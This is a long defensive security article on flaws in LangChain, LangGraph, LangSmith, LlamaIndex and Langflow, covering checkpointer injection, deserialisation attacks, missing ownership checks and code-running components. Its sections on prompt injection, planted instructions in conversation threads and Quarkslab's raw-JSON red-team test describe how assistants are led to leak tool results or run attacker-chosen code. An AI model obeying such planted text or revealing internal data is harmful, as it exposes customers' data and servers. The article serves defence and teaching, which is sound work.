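An attacker can get saved conversations by altering the query that looks them up, or by requesting someone else's conversation if the application doesn't check who owns it. Copies of conversations also go to logging services and to the server that runs the model, and can leak from there.

### What the checkpointer's table contains

LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer saves its snapshots in a table called `checkpoints`. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, gives the table's definition. Each row has identifiers for the thread, the snapshot and the previous snapshot. The `checkpoint` column holds the serialised state, including the messages and tool results. The `metadata` column holds short notes in JSON, such as the step number.

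The table has no column for the conversation's owner. Porat's example metadata includes a `user_id`, but LangGraph treats it like any other metadata, so it doesn't stop the database from returning a row to the wrong person.

A checkpointer can accumulate a lot of data. In *Help Needed*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer reported that 16,000 conversations with 36,542 messages had produced 282,758 snapshots, nearly eight per message, which took up about 30 GB in MongoDB. These are one user's figures, but they illustrate why deleting a message from the latest snapshot may leave many older copies. The MongoDB checkpointer has an optional time limit for stored data, according to LangChain MongoDB's *Source code for langgraph.checkpoint.mongodb.saver*. Setting one reduces how much history a later leak can expose.

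### How a filter name became part of a query

Suppose the kettle shop's history page shows customers their own conversations and lets them filter by topic. The shop has three customers:

| Thread | `user_id` | `topic` | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dana | returns | A leaking kettle, with Dana's address |
| 2 | omar | delivery | A parcel left at the wrong house |
| 3 | priya | returns | A refund, with Priya's bank details |

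When Dana looks for conversations about returns, the program applies two filters. Each has a name, such as `topic`, and a value, such as `returns`. A simplified version of the query looks like this:

```sql
SELECT thread_id, checkpoint FROM checkpoints
WHERE json_extract(metadata, '$.user_id') = ?
  AND json_extract(metadata, '$.topic') = ?
```

`json_extract` finds an entry in the metadata by name. The question marks are parameters, meaning the program sends the values `dana` and `returns` separately from the query. The database compares them with the stored text and never runs them as commands. If Dana typed SQL as the value, she would get no results.

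LangGraph passed filter values as parameters but pasted filter names directly into the query. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, traces the flaw, CVE-2025-67644, to the function `_metadata_predicate`. In the query above, `$.topic` is inside quotation marks, so a filter name containing a quotation mark could end the quoted text early, and the database would read the rest of the name as SQL.

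An attacker could use this to add "or true" to the condition. SQL evaluates "and" before "or", so the added part applies to the whole condition, including the test for Dana's `user_id`:

| Conversation | Owner is Dana and topic is returns | Owner is Dana and topic is returns, or true |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's | True | True |
| Omar's | False | True |
| Priya's | False | True |

The database would then return all three conversations.

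A developer can prevent this by choosing the permitted names in advance:

```python
PATHS = {"topic": "$.topic", "month": "$.month"}

path = PATHS[requested_name]          # an unknown name stops here
rows = db.execute(
    """SELECT thread_id, checkpoint FROM checkpoints
       WHERE json_extract(metadata, '$.user_id') = ?
         AND json_extract(metadata, ?) = ?""",
    (signed_in_user, path, requested_value),
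)
```

None of the customer's text becomes part of the query here, and the owner's name comes from the login session.

LangChain fixed the flaw in langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1, released on 10 December 2025. Porat also found that the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers inserted some numbers, such as the result limit, directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared argument types, so an attacker might have been able to supply SQL instead of a number. LangChain changed these values to parameters too, but OSV lists the change to the result limit as extra hardening rather than a vulnerability.

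### When an outsider can choose the name

An application is exposed to CVE-2025-67644 if it runs its own server with the SQLite checkpointer, lets users fetch conversation history, and accepts filter names from them. Offering the filter names in a drop-down menu doesn't protect it, because an attacker can send the server a name that isn't on the menu.

Tokarev imagines a company whose employees can look up their past conversations with an HR assistant. One employee injects SQL through a crafted filter name and receives everyone's conversations. But the sample code already lets employees choose both the name and value of the only filter. Unless the program also restricts the search to one thread, an employee could enter `user_id` and a colleague's name and read that colleague's conversations without SQL injection.

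LangChain says in the advisory that people who may choose any filter name probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database, so the flaw might not give them anything new. It adds that some applications rely on filters to keep users' data apart. The kettle shop's page does this, because the server adds Dana's `user_id` itself, and the injection cancels it.

The CVSS score of 7.3 is based on an attacker with local access to the system. That makes it too low for a history page on the internet, where any customer could send the crafted name, and too high for an application with no history search. Tokarev describes the SQLite checkpointer as popular for local deployments and development, which probably limited how many strangers' conversations the flaw exposed. LangChain's managed hosting service wasn't affected because it uses PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers choose another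 checkpointer.

### Similar flaws in Redis and MongoDB

Checkpointers for other databases had related flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27022*, the JavaScript checkpointer for Redis pasted both the names and the values of filters into its search queries. Porat's account mentions only the names. It also shortens the package's name to `langgraph-checkpoint-redis`, but the vulnerability record is for the JavaScript package `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis`.

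A MongoDB query is a structured object in which names that begin with a dollar sign are operators, such as "greater than" or "not equal". GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Store-Mongodb package* (2026) describes a flaw in which the Python checkpointer and the MongoDB store's search function accepted these operators in their filters.

In the JavaScript checkpointer for MongoDB, an attacker could put a query operator in the thread identifier. The program expects a string such as "1042", but a browser can send a JSON object instead. According to Corgea's *LangGraph has NoSQL parameter injection in MongoDBSaver, allowing cross-tenant state access*, the checkpointer put that object straight into its query. If the object matched any non-empty identifier, MongoDB could return another customer's snapshot. NVD published *CVE-2026-48121 Detail* on 4 August 2026. The fixed version rejects identifiers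 of the wrong type before running the query.

### From reading conversations to running code

LangGraph has to deserialise a snapshot before it can use it, and two flaws in this step let attackers run code.

The first was CVE-2025-64439, in LangGraph's default serialiser, `JsonPlusSerializer`. The serialiser normally saves data in msgpack, a compact binary format. Before version 3.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package, it switched to JSON if the state contained a lone surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and is invalid by itself. If the JSON contained a dictionary in which `lc` was 2, the loader would call any Python function the dictionary specified.

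GCVE's *GHSA-WWQV-P2PP-99H5* (2025) reproduces a demonstration that uses two requests and no SQL injection. The first request stores a hostile dictionary, and a step in the workflow then returns text with a lone surrogate, which makes LangGraph save the state as JSON. The second request is a harmless greeting in the same thread. When LangGraph reloads the state to continue the conversation, the loader runs the attacker's command.

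An application was at risk if it saved untrusted data with the default serialiser, as most chatbots do. But the demonstration uses a workflow that accepts a whole dictionary from the user, and an ordinary text message wouldn't be enough, as with LangChain's own loader. LangChain fixed this by adding an allowlist for the JSON loader and starting to retire JSON as a save format.

Porat's published attack combines the SQLite injection with a different deserialisation flaw, CVE-2026-28277, which is in the msgpack loader. It has four steps:

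1. The attacker prepares msgpack data that names a Python function and an argument for it.
2. The attacker requests conversation history with a filter name that adds a second query. SQL's `UNION` command merges the results of the two.
3. The second query returns an invented row, with the attacker's data in the `checkpoint` column.
4. LangGraph deserialises every row in the results. When it reaches the invented one, it calls the attacker's function.

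The invented row exists only in the query's results, so the attacker doesn't need to write to the database, and a read-only database account wouldn't stop the attack.

An attacker could probably also have combined the SQL injection with CVE-2025-64439 on servers running a langgraph-checkpoint version older than 3.0. The attacker sets the format of the invented row, so they could label it as JSON without needing a lone surrogate. Porat doesn't demonstrate this combination, and writes that the JSON route doesn't lead to code execution in the version he examined.

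Check Point calls the combined attack critical, but LangChain rates the msgpack flaw moderate in its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), because an attacker would need to change the stored snapshots. LangChain also said it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Porat's attack doesn't need write access, but it depends on the SQL injection that LangChain had fixed three months earlier. The moderate rating is therefore reasonable for servers with that fix but too low for exposed servers without it.

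Check Point says langgraph 1.0.10 fixes the msgpack flaw. According to the advisory, however, it still rebuilds any type of object by default and only logs a warning about unfamiliar ones. To block them, the developer has to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true or supply an allowlist. Strict mode permits a small set of harmless types, such as dates, and can automatically add common LangChain messages and the types the workflow defines. Some checkpointers don't support that automatic list, and with those LangGraph may log a warning and skip the check.

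The JSON loader needed another fix in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), published in June, describes a flaw that could let someone with write access to the snapshots run code. It names the product as LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) lists the affected package as langgraph-checkpoint, which has different version numbers.

| Flaw | What the attacker controls | Package | Repaired version |
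|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | A filter name | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | A filter name or value | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-48121 | The thread identifier | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-mongodb | 1.3.1 |
| CVE-2025-64439 | A dictionary in the saved state | langgraph-checkpoint | 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | The bytes of a snapshot | langgraph | 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
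| CVE-2026-48775 | The bytes of a snapshot | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.1.1 |

### Opening another customer's thread

An attacker doesn't need any of these flaws if the application accepts any thread identifier sent in a request. LangGraph's `get_state` function takes a thread identifier and returns the state saved under it, without checking whether the requester owns the thread. Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so the application has to authenticate users and restrict which threads each one can open.

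Suppose Dana's browser sends her thread number, 1, with every message. She changes it to 2, Omar's thread number. If the history page doesn't check who owns the thread, it shows her Omar's conversation.

The chat window needs the same check. If the shop protected only the history page, Dana could send a message in Omar's thread and ask for a summary of the conversation. LangGraph would load Omar's messages into the prompt, and the model would summarise them for her. Her message would also become part of Omar's history, so she could leave an instruction there for the model to follow the next time Omar wrote.

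Long random identifiers make threads hard to guess, but they can still leak through web addresses, logs and screenshots. Encrypting the database doesn't help in this case, because the program decrypts whichever thread it has been told to open. The shop needs its own record of who started each thread, and has to consult it on every request:

```python
def open_thread(signed_in_user, thread_id):
    if not isinstance(thread_id, str):
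        raise ValueError("Invalid thread")
    if thread_owner(thread_id) != signed_in_user:
        raise PermissionError("This thread belongs to someone else")
    return graph.get_state({"configurable": {"thread_id": thread_id}})
```

The value of `signed_in_user` has to come from the login session, because Dana could change any name that her browser sends. The shop should run the same two tests before it resumes, lists or deletes a thread. The first test would also block the object that attackers could use against the MongoDB checkpointer.

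Corgea says that applications that use only server-issued identifiers are generally safe from the MongoDB flaw. They still need the ownership test if the browser sends the identifier back, because another user could send Omar's identifier, which the server also issued.

Updating LangGraph doesn't add a missing ownership check to an application. A scanner that compares version numbers with published CVEs won't detect the omission either, because the mistake is in the shop's own code.

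### Copies in a logging service

If the shop sends traces to LangSmith, LangSmith stores a copy of Dana's conversation outside the shop's database, and the shop's ownership checks don't apply to that copy. A trace can include what each tool received and returned, so it might contain the whole order record even if the assistant told Dana only that her order qualifies for a return. Miggo Security, which found an account takeover flaw in LangSmith, says traces can also expose database queries, customer records and source code.

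That flaw, CVE-2026-25750, was in LangSmith Studio, a web interface for developers. A link to Studio could specify which server the page should contact, and Studio didn't check the address. An attacker could set up a web page that made a visitor's browser open Studio with the address of the attacker's server. If the visitor was signed in to LangSmith, the browser sent their session token to the attacker, who then had five minutes to use it.

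The victim would be someone who works with the assistant, but an attacker could steal data from every customer whose traces that person can read. The victim wouldn't have to type a password or approve anything.

LangChain changed Studio so that it contacts only addresses listed in the account's settings. Miggo Security gives both 15 and 20 December 2025 as the date of the fix for the cloud service. Organisations that host LangSmith themselves need version 0.12.71 or later. LangChain reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

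LangSmith can mask chosen inputs and outputs, and Miggo Security recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches a logging service. The kettle shop could log order numbers without customers' addresses. Some errors, such as the assistant misreading an address, would be harder to investigate, but an attacker who took over a developer's account would learn much less.

### AgentSmith and the outsider's proxy

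Conversations can also leak on their way to the model. Agents and prompts shared on LangSmith's public hub can include the address of the server that receives their model requests. Noma Security, a security company, found that an attacker could publish an agent that routed these requests through the attacker's own proxy, a server between the user and the model. Noma called the flaw AgentSmith.

A user who found the agent and chose "Try It" would send their conversation through the proxy. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could collect prompts, documents, images, voice recordings and OpenAI API keys. Alger (2025) reports in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* that the proxy could also answer in place of the model. If the user copied the agent into their organisation's workspace, they would copy the proxy setting too, and later conversations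 would also leak.

Noma reported AgentSmith, a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 8.8, to LangChain on 29 October 2024. LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November, months before the vulnerability became public in June 2025. Users now see a warning when they copy an agent with a custom proxy. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* reports that the agent's description page also carries a warning banner.

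LangChain stated that AgentSmith affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, not private agents or enterprise deployments. The malicious agents were public, but an organisation that copied one into its own workspace would have had a private agent with the attacker's proxy in it.

A warning also doesn't protect a program that downloads prompts automatically, because no one is there to read it. LangSmith's library therefore needed a separate fix for CVE-2026-45134 in 2026.

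### An assistant that revealed its tool results

The model can also disclose parts of a conversation that the user was not meant to see. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's unreleased support assistant built with LangChain.

The testers made more than 200 attempts. In the first 129, they asked the assistant about itself, with tactics including disguised questions, fake debugging output and invented tool results. All of these failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and instead asked for answers in raw JSON. The first such request failed, but the second worked.

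For example, the assistant answered an ordinary question about an insurance claim with a polite sentence when the testers asked for prose, but returned the tool's unedited output when they asked for raw JSON. They used the same technique to obtain the names of the assistant's internal agents, its tool calls and their arguments, the results of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff, but they never obtained the system prompt.

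A model can invent convincing JSON, so a single reply is weak evidence of a leak. The testers repeated promising requests in new sessions until they worked reliably. To publish the method without identifying the customer, Quarkslab also built an imitation of the assistant for a fictional health insurer, with five agents, four tools and four internal documents. The imitation uses OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because the testers didn't know which model the customer used. El Yadini cautions that the imitation shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds.

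El Yadini doesn't blame LangChain for the leak. The assistant's protection was a rule in its system prompt that covered users' requests but not the model's answers. A request for JSON didn't look like a question about the assistant's internals, so the rule didn't stop it. In the imitation, the endpoint behind the chat window also returned the model's output unchanged. An application's developer decides both what the rule covers and what the endpoint returns.

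Keeping sensitive data out of the prompt is safer than filtering the output, though El Yadini considers output filtering the only reliable fix. A filter can catch known field names and document titles, but an attacker might ask the model to translate or rephrase them. To keep such data out, the kettle shop's order lookup could give the model only the delivery date and whether the kettle qualifies for a return, and its search could skip documents written for staff. A customer who asked for raw JSON would then get little that the shop wanted to hide.

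This is only one test, and El Yadini doesn't report that the assistant revealed other customers' conversations. With a correct ownership check, the prompt would contain only the current customer's messages, so asking for another format wouldn't give the model access to anyone else's.

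## What happens when a framework runs what the model writes?

Quarkslab's testers got only text from the assistant they attacked. If a framework runs the model's reply as code or a database query, a similar request can delete data or give the attacker control of the server.

### From a sentence to a running program

Suppose the kettle shop adds an assistant that answers staff questions about sales, such as "How many kettles did we sell in March?" Models often make mistakes when they add up long tables, so the developer uses `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, a ready-made LangChain function for analysing them. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, traced what such an agent does:

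1. LangChain puts the question into a prompt template and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with Python code.
3. LangChain passes the code to `exec`, Python's built-in function for running text as a program.
4. The application shows the result to the user.

A developer could easily overlook the third step, because "pandas dataframe" is just a Python term for a table.

An attacker who can influence the prompt may be able to choose the code that the framework runs, for example by hiding an instruction in a delivery note that ends up in the sales table. Liu and colleagues collected 51 applications that might be vulnerable and successfully attacked 17, achieving remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. Because they had looked for applications that used risky functions, this one-third success rate is not an estimate for LLM applications in general.

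The prompt template gives little protection. A prompt doesn't keep the developer's instructions separate from the customer's text the way a parameterized database query does, and the model may follow an instruction from either. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* therefore recommends treating all model output as potentially malicious, and as under the control of anyone who contributed text to the prompt.

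NVIDIA also recommends that each action use only the lowest privileges held by any of those contributors. The author of a product review isn't allowed to issue refunds, so under this rule the kettle shop's assistant couldn't issue one after reading a review. That would stop many attacks, but also a lot of legitimate work.

Lynch and Harang (2025), from the same NVIDIA team, again warned developers in *From Prompts to Pwns* that attackers may control the model behind an agent. LangChain (2023) pointed out that a model can also write a destructive request by mistake, without an attacker.

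### What the output can reach

The damage depends on what the program does with the model's output:

| Use of the model's output | Server's files | Keys | Saved conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order by its number | No | No | No |
| Run it as a database query | Rarely | Only keys stored in the database | Any that the database login can read |
| Run it as Python in the main program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

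In a single reply, Python code that runs inside the assistant can read `settings.json`, print the environment variables and retrieve every customer's conversations through the open database connection. The attacker doesn't need a path traversal flaw to reach the files or an injection flaw to reach the conversations. The code can also send what it finds to another server, unless the shop restricts outgoing connections.

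A query usually affects only the database, but some databases can also act on the server they run on. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in LlamaIndex's search component for the DuckDB database, CVE-2024-11958. The component pasted the user's search text into an SQL query, so an attacker could make DuckDB write a file to the server and install an extension that runs system commands. The attack used the search text rather than the model's output, but a model that writes its own queries for such a database could cause the same damage.

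### How often unchecked output is the cause

Shen and colleagues traced 68 flaws to agents' tools. In 52 of them (76.5 percent), a program passed unchecked model output to a tool. In another 15, the program passed the user's own input to the tool. The remaining flaw was a cryptographic key in the source code. Unchecked model output was also the most common cause among all 221 flaws they collected.

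Ma and colleagues sorted their 41 model-dependent flaws into five categories:

| What the program does with the model's output | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or as an expression | 20 | LangChain's calculator, LLMMathChain |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | A query in SQL or Cypher |
| Lets it select a tool or supply the tool's arguments | 7 | CVE-2025-5273 in mcp-markdownify-server |
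| Displays it as formatted content | 4 | Unsafe HTML in a chat window |
| Parses it or uses it to select a function | 3 | CVE-2025-9141 in vLLM's tool-call parser |

Saving and reloading the output can be dangerous too, as LangChain's marked dictionaries showed.

### The calculator that ran Python

LLMMathChain, an early LangChain component, answered maths questions by asking the model for Python code and then running it. NVIDIA's team told the model to repeat code that they supplied. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, repeated it and LangChain ran it, which let the team read a file on the server. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a CVSS score of 9.8.

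Someone outside NVIDIA had already reported the problem on GitHub on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain hadn't fixed the problem. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected but doesn't name a fixed version. NVIDIA says its attack no longer worked as of 0.0.141, so 0.0.141 is the safer minimum version.

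LangChain replaced the Python interpreter with numexpr, a library that evaluates mathematical expressions. According to the commit message, reproduced on a copy of LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, the new version scored the same as the old one on a limited set of maths problems. The restriction apparently had little effect on performance, since calculations rarely require opening files.

But numexpr itself used `eval`, a Python function that runs an expression as code, so an attacker could run their own code with a crafted expression. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) says that LangChain responded by making numexpr optional in version 0.0.308. This didn't protect people who used the calculator, because LLMMathChain still required numexpr. The fix that helped them came in numexpr 2.8.5, which, according to Miggo's *CVE 2023 39631*, rejects certain characters that such attacks rely on.

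LangChain has since deprecated LLMMathChain and scheduled its removal for version 1.0. The suggested replacement also uses numexpr, but through a tool that the model calls with an expression. The tool gives numexpr no access to the program's global variables and supplies only the constants pi and e. LangChain also has a separate package for older components, langchain-classic, which it will maintain for security vulnerabilities only until December 2026, according to its *Chains* page.

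LangChain repeated the mistake in another maths component, LLMSymbolicMathChain, which it added on 5 October 2023, five weeks after the numexpr advisory. The component passed the model's output to a function in the algebra library SymPy that also uses `eval`, so an attacker could again run code. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) lists versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0 of the langchain-experimental package as affected. The lower limit is probably wrong, because the component was already several months old in February 2024, when the package had only reached version 0.0.52.

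Removing dangerous functions from Python isn't a reliable alternative. In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, Reiner (2024) describes running arbitrary code through a calculator in another project, LoLLMs, even though its developers had disabled Python's built-in functions and allowed only mathematical names.

A simple calculator can avoid `eval` altogether:

```python
OPERATIONS = {
    ast.Add: operator.add,
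    ast.Sub: operator.sub,
    ast.Mult: operator.mul,
    ast.Div: operator.truediv,
}

def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        left, right = calculate(node.left), calculate(node.right)
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](left, right)
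    raise ValueError("Only simple arithmetic is allowed")

answer = calculate(ast.parse(model_output, mode="eval").body)
```

`ast.parse` turns the text into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the expression, without running it, even in `eval` mode. For `3 * 24.5`, the tree has a multiplication with two numbers below it, and `calculate` returns 73.5. If the model writes a function call, `calculate` stops because that kind of node isn't on its list. For the same reason, it rejects square roots and even negative numbers until the developer adds them. The program should also limit the length of the text, because a deeply nested expression can crash the parser.

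### Questions that become database queries

LlamaIndex's `NLSQLRetriever` lets people search a database in plain English. It fills a template with the user's question, a description of the tables and the database's SQL dialect, then runs the query the model writes. Shen and colleagues describe how a user could exploit this flaw (CVE-2024-23751) by entering an instruction to delete a table. If the model writes the corresponding command, LlamaIndex runs it, deleting the table and its data.

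An attacker could also use it to read data. If the kettle shop kept its conversations in the same database as its products, a customer might ask for everyone's messages the same way they would ask for the price of a kettle, without needing to know any SQL.

Query parameters fixed LangGraph's history search because the developer had written the query and an outsider supplied only one part of it. They can't fix the flaw in `NLSQLRetriever`, where the model writes the whole query and there is no trusted command to keep separate from the outsider's text. The database runs the query because it is valid and comes from a login with permission to run it.

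LlamaIndex didn't treat this as a bug in its own code. The developer who said text-to-SQL would always be open to exploits also said that people who build applications with it are responsible for using it safely. LlamaIndex's documentation recommends restricted database roles, read-only databases and sandboxing, but leaves application developers to set these up.

LangChain had a similar flaw in `SQLDatabaseChain`, CVE-2023-32785, which NVIDIA could still exploit in version 0.0.193. A third component that NVIDIA tested, `APIChain`, let the model choose a web address, so an attacker could use it for server-side request forgery (SSRF). Pedro, Coimbra, Castro, Carreira and Santos (2025) examined SQL attacks made through prompts, which they called prompt-to-SQL injections, in applications built with LangChain and LlamaIndex.

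Graph databases such as Neo4j, which store items and the links between them, have the same problem as SQL databases. Many use a query language called Cypher. LangChain's `GraphCypherQAChain` uses a model to turn a question into Cypher, runs the query and has the model write an answer from the results. If the kettle shop used it, this vulnerability, CVE-2024-8309, might let a customer's question produce a query that follows the links from every customer to their orders, or one that deletes them all.

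LangChain responded by adding a setting, `allow_dangerous_requests`, that developers must turn on before `GraphCypherQAChain` will work. This makes the danger harder to miss, but the component runs the same queries once the setting is on. LangChain is also retiring langchain-community, the package that contained the component, in favour of a separate package for each provider, according to a reply to VaibhavBhinge's *Recommended migration path for tools and integrations following the langchain-community sunset?* on LangChain's forum. Teams that use the component should therefore get it from LangChain's Neo4j package.

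### PALChain and the failure of filtering

LangChain's longest attempt to filter model-written code was in PALChain, a component based on a technique called program-aided language models. Like the calculator, PALChain had a model write Python and then ran it. But it was meant for reasoning problems as well as arithmetic, so LangChain couldn't just replace Python with a maths library.

At first PALChain ran the model's code without checking it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258*, published on 3 July 2023, records that an attacker could use PALChain to run any code. LangChain added a filter that parsed the model's code into a syntax tree before PALChain ran it. According to Palo Alto Networks, the filter could reject import statements, which load additional Python modules, and calls to four functions that run commands or code.

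On 31 July 2023, LangChain announced in a post whose title began "Goodbye CVEs" that it had moved every component with a CVE into a new package, langchain-experimental. The main package no longer included PALChain, but developers could still install it from the new package and run much the same code.

On 1 September, Palo Alto Networks reported a way around the filter. Python can load a module through an ordinary function call as well as an import statement, and that function wasn't one of the four on the blocklist. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day and later extended the blocklist.

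GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) says the bypass affects langchain-experimental "before 0.0.306". This must be the main LangChain package's version number, because langchain-experimental was still far below 0.0.306 months later. A team looking for that release of langchain-experimental would not have found it.

The next bypass used introspection, which lets a Python program examine its own objects. Code could start with a harmless object such as a piece of text and follow the connections between Python's classes until it reached a function that runs commands. It didn't need to import anything or call a blocked function by name. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists eight special names that the filter failed to block. LangChain blocked them in version 0.0.52 of the experimental package.

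While reviewing that change, a LangChain developer renamed it because the team could no longer claim that it prevented arbitrary code execution. The developer wrote that approaches that filter out parts of the syntax tree, instead of permitting only approved parts, were "impossible to guarantee". LangChain's commit log lists the change under a title with the weaker phrase "enhance protection".

The filter failed because it checked only the names in the code, and Python code can reach the same function in many ways. An allowlist of operations, like the toy calculator's, would avoid this problem, but it would prevent PALChain from running most of the programs that made it useful.

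Shen and colleagues present the experimental package as the compromise LangChain chose after this admission, but LangChain had created the package more than six months before it released the fix for the second bypass. It had also warned PALChain's users not to rely on the filter. LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* calls sandboxing Python and SQL "a very hard problem" and says that isolation has to happen outside the package's process. It makes users responsible for setting that up.

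PALChain received another CVE in June 2024. NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail* says that versions before 0.0.61 gave access to Python without requiring the developer to opt in, because the previous fix was incomplete. LangChain's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* added a setting called `allow_dangerous_code`, which is off by default. The note beside it warns that the filter "will not deter sophisticated attackers".

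LangChain has since abandoned the package. Ecosyste.ms lists its repository as archived, with the last change on 22 May 2026. Developers can still install version 0.4.2 from LangChain's download page, which carries a warning that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox. LangChain probably won't fix any new ways around the filter.

### What each protection costs

Developers can limit the damage in three main ways, and each takes away something that the application might need:

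| Protection | What an attacker might still do | What the application loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Read any data the account can read | Updates through model-written queries |
| Restricted language | Exploit a bug in the program that evaluates it | Tasks that the language can't express |
| Isolated execution | Misuse whatever is inside the sandbox | Speed, and direct changes to the outside system |

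For its own SQL component, LangChain recommends an account that can only read, and only from the tables it needs. The kettle shop's sales assistant doesn't need names or addresses, so the developer could create a view, which works like a table but shows only selected data:

```sql
CREATE VIEW sales AS
SELECT product, month, quantity FROM orders;

GRANT SELECT ON sales TO sales_assistant;
```

If the `sales_assistant` account has no other permissions, the model can't use it to delete an order or find Dana's address, whatever query it writes. It could still write a query that slows the database, so the shop also needs a time limit on queries.

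A read-only account isn't enough for an assistant that serves customers, because Dana should see her own orders but not Omar's. Liu and colleagues mention rewriting the model's queries as another proposed defence. For example, the program might replace the `orders` table in each query with just Dana's orders. But rewriting arbitrary SQL correctly is difficult, so a database that restricts access to individual rows is safer where one is available.

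A restricted language works well when the task is narrow. The model could choose from a list of prepared queries and supply a month or a product as a parameter, instead of writing SQL. Staff would get quick answers to common questions but would have to ask the developer to add a query for anything else.

When an application needs to run open-ended Python, isolation is the only defense that leaves most of the language available. A container that holds a copy of the sales table and no keys could run any analysis the model writes. An attacker who took control of the code would get the sales figures but not the shop's conversations. The container should also have no internet access unless the analysis requires it, because the code could use it to send the table elsewhere.

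Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that traditional sandboxes were too large for lightweight applications and that strict limits could break a framework's features. Shen and colleagues add that a service with millions of users can't realistically create a container for every session. If it reuses containers, one customer's code may find data left by another customer's code. Hosted sandboxes such as LangSmith's spare developers some of the work, but someone still has to decide what each sandbox can access.

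Isolation also doesn't suit an agent whose job is to change something outside the sandbox. To record a return, the kettle shop's assistant has to update the real order database. Shen and colleagues recommend replacing general tools that run code or queries with narrower tools. The shop could write a tool that accepts an order number and a reason, checks that the signed-in customer owns the order, and runs one fixed update. A prompt injection could still make the assistant request a return that Dana didn't want, so the tool should ask her to confirm before it runs the update.

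## Have attackers used these flaws, and how many systems are exposed?

Attackers have exploited the visual builder Langflow many times since 2025, often to collect the keys it holds. They have also used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the model gateway LiteLLM. None of these attacks used the LangChain or LangGraph flaws described so far, but an attack on a library is much harder to notice than an attack on a server.

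### What counts as an attack

Reports of "active exploitation" can describe events of very different seriousness. Suppose the kettle shop runs a Langflow server that holds its keys:

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher steals a key from their own copy of Langflow | The attack works in that set-up |
| Scanning | A stranger's program asks the shop's server which version of Langflow it runs | Someone is looking for targets |
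| Attempted exploitation | A stranger sends a request that would reveal the key on a vulnerable version | Someone tried to get in |
| Confirmed theft | The shop finds that a stranger has copied its key | Someone succeeded |

Much of the evidence about Langflow comes from decoys, servers that security companies put online for attackers to find. Decoys are good evidence of what attackers look for and how quickly they act, but not of how many companies they have stolen from, because copying data from a decoy takes nothing from real users.

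The US agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of exploitation, and gives federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each one. An entry is stronger evidence of exploitation than a scan, but it doesn't include the number of victims or their losses.

### From advisory to attack in 20 hours

Attackers were already exploiting Langflow in 2025. One of its web addresses checks the Python code that users write for their workflows. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone could use that address to run code on the server without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). The security company TrendAI ran Langflow decoys from May 2025 until July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit the same address.

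On 17 March 2026, an advisory for CVE-2026-33017 described another way to run code on Langflow without logging in. Langflow lets people publish workflows that visitors can use without an account. The endpoint that builds these public workflows also accepted a workflow definition from the visitor and ran any Python code in it without a sandbox.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on the security company's decoy systems. The first attempt came about 20 hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a ready-made exploit on GitHub. The advisory apparently gave attackers enough information to write their own, since it named the vulnerable endpoint and explained how to inject code.

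The same harmless test, a command that reports which account Langflow runs under, came from each of the first four source addresses. Sysdig thinks these addresses probably belonged to one person with a scanning tool. Other attackers then used their own scripts to list folders and try to download more software. About 25 hours after the advisory, one attacker printed all the environment variables, searched for databases and `.env` files, and read the `.env` files.

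Sysdig counted only six source addresses in two days, and two of them sent what they found to the same server, so there were probably fewer than six attackers. They took credentials, but from decoys. CISA added the Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 25 March with a deadline of 8 April, according to GCVE. Langflow versions before 1.9.0 are vulnerable, according to Paganini (2026) in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*.

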